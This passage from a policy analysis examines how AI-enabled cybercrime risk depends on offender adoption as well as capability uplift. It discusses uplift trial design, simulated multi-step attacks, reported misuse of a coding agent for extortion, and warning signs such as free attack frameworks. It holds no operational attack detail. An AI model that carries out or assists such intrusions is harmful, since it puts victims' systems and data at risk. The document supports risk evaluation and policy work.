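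The rule also assumes that the chance stays the same from one attempt to the next. A tool that provides real uplift would change that chance, so only attempts made with the tool would count as trials. If capable models have been available for two years, the relevant clean record is two years long, which gives an upper limit of 78% a year.

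## What this means for threat models and uplift evaluations

The absence of past attacks is weak evidence about the risk of rare, catastrophic ones. Fraud and hacking are common enough that threat models can be based on estimates of how many offenders will adopt a tool and how much more harm each adopter will do. An uplift evaluation helps estimate the added harm per adopter but is of very little help in estimating the number of adopters.

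### Adding adoption to the harm equation

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 offenders each make ten attempts a year and succeed 2% of the time, so they complete 2,000 crimes. A new AI tool doubles the success rate to 4% for those who use it. If all of them adopt it, they complete 4,000 crimes. If only 5% adopt it, the 500 adopters complete 200 crimes and the other 9,500 offenders complete 1,900, for a total of 2,100. An evaluation would measure the same doubling in both cases, although crime rises by 100% with full adoption and by 5% with 5% adoption.

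The example treats adopters as average offenders. If the 500 adopters were unusually active and made 100 attempts each, doubling their success rate would add 1,000 crimes instead of 100. A threat model therefore needs separate adoption rates for different kinds of offender. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends this because criminal groups, terrorists and states can produce very different outcomes with the same capabilities.

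Murray and colleagues assume full adoption in their models. They mention that a modeller could multiply the result by the chance that an offender gets unrestricted access, but they left this factor out because determined offenders could get around most safeguards at the time. Adoption also depends on how many offenders with access use the tool. If half of all offenders could get a tool and a tenth of those used it, adoption would be 5%.

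Some frictions got into their estimates anyway. For most of their nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate cybersecurity experts. In two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk was lower with late-2025 AI than with no AI. The explanation in the simulated responses was that the tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, though Murray and colleagues attributed part of the drop to the way the model estimated its uncertainty. The number of attempts per offender was never the main source of added risk, and one reason given in the simulated responses was fear of the police. A language model's output is weak evidence about real offenders. But if a modeller builds friction into the number of attempts without labelling it, nobody can adjust the estimate when the friction falls.

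Even if only a small share of cybercriminals adopt AI, they can add a lot of damage because the total is already large. Anterola and colleagues start from the estimate in *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI doubled the harm each adopter did, 5% adoption would add $25 billion a year, and 0.2% would add $1 billion.

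There is no agreed threshold for how much added harm is too much. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, the publisher's page for the same research, raises a 10% increase in cybercrime, or about $50 billion, as one possible threshold. Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion as a reference point, borrowed from California's SB 53, although that law applies the figure to damage from a single incident, not a yearly total. With 5% adoption, the added harm would be below the first threshold and far above the second.

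### How fast low adoption can grow

Low adoption today is weak reassurance if adoption is growing quickly. Suppose the odds of adoption start at 1 to 99 (one adopter for every 99 offenders who haven't adopted) and double every four months. The table applies this to the same 10,000 offenders.

| Time | Odds | Adoption | Crimes a year at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1:99 | 1% | 2,020 |
| Four months | 2:99 | 2% | 2,040 |
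| One year | 8:99 | 7% | 2,150 |
| Two years | 64:99 | 39% | 2,785 |
| Three years | 512:99 | 84% | 3,676 |

After a year, an analyst could reasonably report that the tool had made little difference. After two years, crime would be almost 40% higher than without the tool. Odds that double at a steady rate produce the S-shaped curve from Rogers's theory.

If the odds doubled only once a year, adoption would be about 4% after two years. The growth rate therefore matters more than the current level, but it is much harder to measure. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen offenders would find about ten adopters at the start and 20 four months later, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and nobody has a random sample of offenders to survey. Growth could also stop, as it does for tools that turn out not to work, so the table shows what could follow low adoption, not what will happen.

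### Factors behind adoption and impact

Modellers who can't measure the growth rate can at least consider what would drive it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda list four factors that make offenders more likely to adopt an AI capability and three that determine how much harm follows. The table's phishing column mostly follows their assessment, and the last column applies the same factors to the intrusions that governments described in autumn 2026.

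| Factor | AI-written phishing | AI-run intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption: lower costs | Yes, though writing was a small part of the cost | Yes, agents replace hours of skilled work |
| Adoption: larger scale | Little change, since senders could already reach millions | Yes, agents can attack many targets day and night |
| Adoption: ease of use | Yes | Yes, once free frameworks existed |
| Adoption: avoiding defences | Possibly, through more fluent writing | No, the frameworks are easy to detect |
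| Impact: who adopts | Anyone from opportunists to states | Criminals and state-backed groups |
| Impact: new kinds of attack | No | No, mostly familiar weaknesses |
| Impact: more attackers | Few, since phishing takes more than an email | Probably some, but nobody has counted them |

For phishing, the adoption factors suggest that criminals will take up AI quickly, and the impact factors suggest that it will do little extra harm. Both predictions may have been right. Lukošiūtė and Swanda thought the first had failed because they saw no surge in attacks, but attack counts don't measure adoption. A phisher who has a chatbot write the same number of emails as before has adopted AI without changing the count.

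Lukošiūtė and Swanda also assessed hacking assistance, asking three leading 2024 models 100 neutrally worded technical questions. The models answered at least 90% of the time and were correct 33% to 55% of the time. Despite these scores, Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, because the help saved skilled people some time but would not take a beginner through a whole attack.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also described developments that would change their minds, including an open-source tool that automated the work attackers do after breaking in, and agents that no longer took "immense skill to build". More than a year and a half later, the frameworks behind the autumn intrusions fit both descriptions quite well. But they gave no date for either development, so a reader in early 2025 would not have known how long there was to prepare.

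The list also doesn't weight its factors. Attackers adopted the frameworks even though they were noisy, so cost, scale and ease of use evidently outweighed the risk of detection, but anyone using the list beforehand would have had to guess that.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts evidence about harmful uses of AI into three stages. *Plausibility* is whether a system can do something harmful even once, which experts usually test by trying to get the system to do it. *Performance* is how well the system does it, including how reliably, cheaply and easily compared with other tools. *Observed use* is whether people use the system this way in practice. Investigators at this stage also look at who uses it, for what exactly and how often.

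Phishing passed the first stage as soon as a chatbot wrote a convincing email, and trials on real employees later supplied evidence for the second. Someone who considered only those two stages would have predicted a lot of misuse. At the third stage, developers found phishers among their users but couldn't tell how many there were or whether they caught more victims. Someone using the framework would have forecast that phishers would use AI to an unmeasured extent, and that is still about the best forecast anyone can make.

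For intrusions, the stages came out of order. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent for extortion, eight months before any model completed the 32-step simulated attack. People can profit from an agent before it can do the whole job, because they can do the rest themselves. Goldstein and Sastry accept that real assessments are less tidy than their three stages, and they wrote mainly about people using AI rather than agents acting alone.

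If someone had applied the framework in July 2026, the third stage would have shown a handful of cases and forums with little sign of agents running attacks. Goldstein and Sastry warn against projecting such a result forward, because offenders who ignored one generation of tools may adopt the next. They also warn that undetected cases may differ from the ones investigators find. These warnings would have been useful in July, but they would not have given anyone a reason to expect a rise in September.

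Observed use can also correct a threat model that focuses on the wrong crime. According to Goldstein and Sastry, American analysts in the 1980s feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks. The problem that emerged instead was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

### What evaluations could measure

Evaluators can't observe adoption in a laboratory, but they could make their results much more useful for predicting it.

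Measured uplift depends heavily on what tools the comparison group has. Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise attracted policymakers' attention, although it did not compare the chatbot with an ordinary search engine. For cybercrime, a fair evaluation would give the comparison group the ready-made scripts and rented services that offenders use now.

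Comparing each model only with the latest alternatives can hide a large cumulative increase in what offenders can do. If every new model is 20% better than the one before, no single release looks dangerous, but five releases in a row make offenders about two and a half times as effective. According to the policy that Anterola and colleagues quote, OpenAI avoids this for biological and chemical threats by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. An evaluation could report both how much AI has added in total since 2021 and how much an offender would gain by switching from today's tools to the new model.

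The choice of participants matters just as much. Zhang wants evaluators to specify the offender's skills, money and time before a test, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. This would make it harder for evaluators to choose afterwards which offenders a result applies to. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that participants often use AI less than researchers expect. Some don't realise that they can upload a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. Most experts interviewed for the standard thought that participants in tests of maximum capability should have training or experience with AI.

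Training participants makes sense for finding an upper limit on uplift. A trained participant with an unrestricted model resembles someone who has already adopted the tool, so the result helps estimate harm per adopter but not the number of adopters. To learn about adoption, researchers could give people both their usual tools and the AI, pay them by results, deduct money for mistakes that would have exposed a real criminal, and count how many still used the AI at the end. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, some novices had a similar choice of tools, but their mistakes carried no risk of arrest.

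Evaluators often report the best performance they can get, but offenders care about cost and reliability. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend adding economic figures, and cite a finding that AI did some tasks for about a thirtieth of the cost of human labour. Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% on the simulated attack when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), so a success rate is hard to interpret without a stated token budget.

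The cheapest tool per success may also be the wrong choice when failures cost money. In this invented comparison, a failure costs the offender either nothing or $500, for example because the victim blocks the offender's access.

| Tool | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success | Cost per success if a failure costs $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | $400 | 90% | $444 | $500 |
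| Cheap agent | $50 | 30% | $167 | $1,333 |

To fill in the last column, testers would have to count the steps that expose the user, such as actions that set off an alarm or requests that an AI company's monitoring would flag. Scoring each step only as a success or a failure leaves out this exposure. Murray and colleagues give the example of an intruder who gets in but leaks identifying information on the way. Their models count that step as a success, and some treat avoiding detection as certain.

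Tests also tend to cover the steps that are easiest to score. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's 100 questions included none on breaking into a network or moving through it. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, so they used scores on hacking tasks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends testing every stage of an attack. Testing every stage is an improvement, but a model could do well at nine stages out of ten and still fail at the one that limits the crime.

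The UK AI Security Institute starts from the crime instead. It identifies the critical stages where AI could help criminals most, then tests whether models have reached a turning point there. It is hard to know which stages are critical. In Murray and colleagues' models, the largest gains from AI are in breaking in, running malicious code and causing the final damage. Anterola and colleagues report that the bottlenecks in the 32-step simulated attack were moving through the network and getting the data out. Neither analysis covers negotiating with victims, which may be the bottleneck for a gang with more victims than it can handle. A test of that step would measure how many negotiations one person could manage with and without AI.

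### Measuring people working with AI

Vaccaro and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for improving uplift trials. They want every trial to compare three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The main measure, the uplift ratio, compares people's performance with and without AI. A second ratio compares the performance of people with AI to that of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. If the AI alone outperforms the people alone and this second ratio is below 1, human involvement is making the results worse, and a threat model should probably include offenders who leave the work to an AI agent.

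Researchers can't ask people to commit real crimes, so they need harmless stand-in tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring tasks on features such as complexity, expertise and detectability, then checking that performance on a stand-in predicts performance on similar tasks. They suggest it should explain more than 25% of the variation. In an appendix, however, they accept a correlation of only 0.25 between uplift on the two tasks, which would explain about 6% of the variation. They also call for measuring uplift on the dangerous task itself, which the stand-in was supposed to avoid. In practice, researchers would have to validate stand-ins against other harmless tasks and hope that the relationship held for harmful ones.

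Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They therefore want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, such as a fivefold improvement. Detecting a rise in success from 5% to 25% would take about 76 people in each group, close to the size of Hong and colleagues' trial. But in the example at the start of this section, raising the success rate from 2% to 4% was enough to double crime, and detecting that rise would take about 1,900 people in each group. A fivefold threshold may suit some rare and difficult crimes, but it is much too high for common ones.

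The ratio can mislead in other ways. A rise from 1% to 5% gives a ratio of 5 and a rise from 20% to 60% gives a ratio of 3, but the second rise adds ten times as many successes per attempt. An infinite ratio could easily be luck in a small trial, since one success with AI and none without is enough to produce it. Reporting both success rates alongside the ratio would avoid most of these problems.

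Trials take months, and new models appear much faster. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how uplift depends on benchmark scores, estimating each new model's uplift from its scores, and running a new trial only when the estimate passes a threshold. There is little data for working out that relationship. Their review of published studies contains nine uplift ratios, all from biology, ranging from 0.94 to 2.5, and only one of the studies released its data.

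A ratio below 1 means that people did worse with AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that seeking statistical power makes little sense, because regulators don't currently need a single yes or no, and that researchers should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. Anyone studying adoption would learn a lot from such descriptions, including when participants stopped trusting the AI and what they used instead. But companies do make yes-or-no decisions about releasing models, and a detailed description of ten people can't establish how often a tool works. A large trial that kept its chat records could measure how often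 the tool works and also show how people used it.

### The case for discounting

If frictions keep adoption at 5%, a developer might reasonably argue that the estimated harm should be about a twentieth of what full adoption would cause. Restricting a model also affects its many legal users, and researchers who study an attack nobody wants to carry out have less time to study one that is already happening. Lukošiūtė and Swanda make this point about researchers' time, citing a decade of work on adversarial examples as a warning. Mai and colleagues likewise acknowledge that testing capability alone can produce inaccurate risk estimates because it leaves out costs and barriers to entry.

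*A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, concludes that AI's medium-term effect on cyber risk depends on access to the best tools, computing power and economic incentives. If those factors determine the risk, a forecast that ignores them will be wrong.

Some thresholds require a judgement about adoption, even if nobody states it. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", and nobody can estimate that without assuming how many people will use the model. OpenAI's thresholds refer only to what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not the other's.

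### The case against discounting

An evaluation is most useful before offenders adopt the tool. If it takes eight months to agree on new safeguards and put them in place, a government in the earlier example that began work when adoption reached 7% would finish when it reached 24%. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that broad testing can work as an early warning, and that a capability nobody wants today could become attractive after an unexpected change.

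The change can also come quickly. The rise in AI-run intrusions began within weeks of Lyne and MacColl's well-argued forecast of limited adoption. A developer who had discounted the risk because of that forecast would have been relying on a friction that was about to disappear.

Open-weight models make the problem worse because, as Zhang points out, a developer can't withdraw them after release, so the right estimate covers the model's whole useful life. In the example, a discount based on 1% adoption would be badly wrong three years later, when adoption was 84%. The example somewhat overstates the effect of one release, since offenders would probably have switched to better models by then. But Zhang cites estimates that open-weight models trail the leading commercial ones by only six months to a year, so a friction that depends on weak open models may not last much longer than that.

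Agents could also make the number of adopters much less important. Anterola and colleagues note that if AI runs attacks autonomously at machine speed, the number of attacks may depend on the AI rather than the number of offenders. Suppose that five of the 10,000 offenders each used agents to make 10,000 attempts, with a 4% success rate. They would complete 2,000 crimes, as many as everyone else combined, so 0.05% adoption would double crime unless the offenders ran into another bottleneck.

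Evaluators who lower a risk estimate to account for friction may also be lowering one that is already too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that tests can fail to reveal a model's full abilities, and that outsiders have reportedly got more out of some models than pre-release tests did. Developers have a commercial interest in a low estimate, and outsiders can check a claim about a benchmark score much more easily than one about what criminals will choose to do.

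Even a large and accurate discount for adoption frictions leaves a serious risk from rare attackers who could kill thousands. For common crimes, whether a discount is acceptable depends mostly on whether somebody can reverse the resulting decision in time. If somebody notices that adoption is rising, a developer can tighten the safeguards on a hosted model, but not on weights that people have already downloaded.

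### Separate figures and agreed warning signs

A reasonable compromise is to leave the discount out of the capability result and publish an adoption estimate beside it. For the invented tool, a report would give the success rates of 2% and 4%, the estimate that 5% of offenders use it, and the range from 2,100 crimes now to 4,000 if everyone adopts it. Police deciding where to send investigators this year would use the lower figure, while a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights would plan for the higher one.

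The estimate needs a date and a list of signs that would show it is obsolete. Parts of this approach already exist. The AI Security Institute analyses anonymised usage data alongside its capability tests, Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend tracking how accessible each capability is, and *AI Security Priorities* calls for policy triggers tied to specific thresholds. The following signs would suit an estimate for AI-run intrusions.

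| Sign | Where to look | What to reassess |
|---|---|---|
| A model completes a whole simulated attack | Capability tests | How much of the work still needs a person |
| An open-weight model matches the tested model | The same tests, run again | Whether monitoring and guardrails still limit access |
| A free tool packages the capability | Public software collections | How many offenders have the skill to use it |
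| AI becomes cheaper per success than a hired specialist | Test costs and underground prices | How much offenders gain by switching |
| Several unrelated groups use it regularly | Investigators, police and AI developers | The current adoption estimate |

Anterola and colleagues propose the first of these as a minimum threshold for the whole industry, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. To prevent one lucky run from triggering it, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the method they name, any success puts the lower end above zero (one success in ten runs gives about 0.25%), so one lucky run would still trigger the threshold. That is tolerable if the consequence is a reassessment, but much less so if it is a ban.

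Models first completed the 32-step attack in April 2026, so this sign would have appeared about five months before intrusions rose. For phishing, a comparable sign would have appeared by 2023 and led to a reassessment that found no clear increase in harm. That false alarm would have taken some analysts' time, a small loss compared with restricting a model unnecessarily or missing a real surge.

A warning sign based on adoption has to appear early enough to leave time for a response. If new safeguards take eight months and the odds of adoption double every four months, work has to begin when adoption is at about 2.7% for the safeguards to be ready before it passes 10%. If the odds double every two months, work has to begin at 0.7%, which is probably too low for anyone to detect. Signs that come before adoption, such as a free tool or a capable open-weight model, are therefore more useful than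 confirmed cases.

Developers would have to commit to the signs in advance, because they would be tempted to explain one away once a product is ready. Anterola and colleagues compare two models from April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as "High" for cybersecurity under its own policy and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview did better on the simulated attack, but Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic still kept the model from general release, as Zhang notes, but outsiders had no written rule to help them predict what it would do with the next one.

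No regulator can yet enforce a shared threshold. Under SB 53, California can penalise a developer only for failing to follow its own published framework. If a developer included its warning signs in that framework, along with what it would do when one appeared, the state could enforce that commitment.
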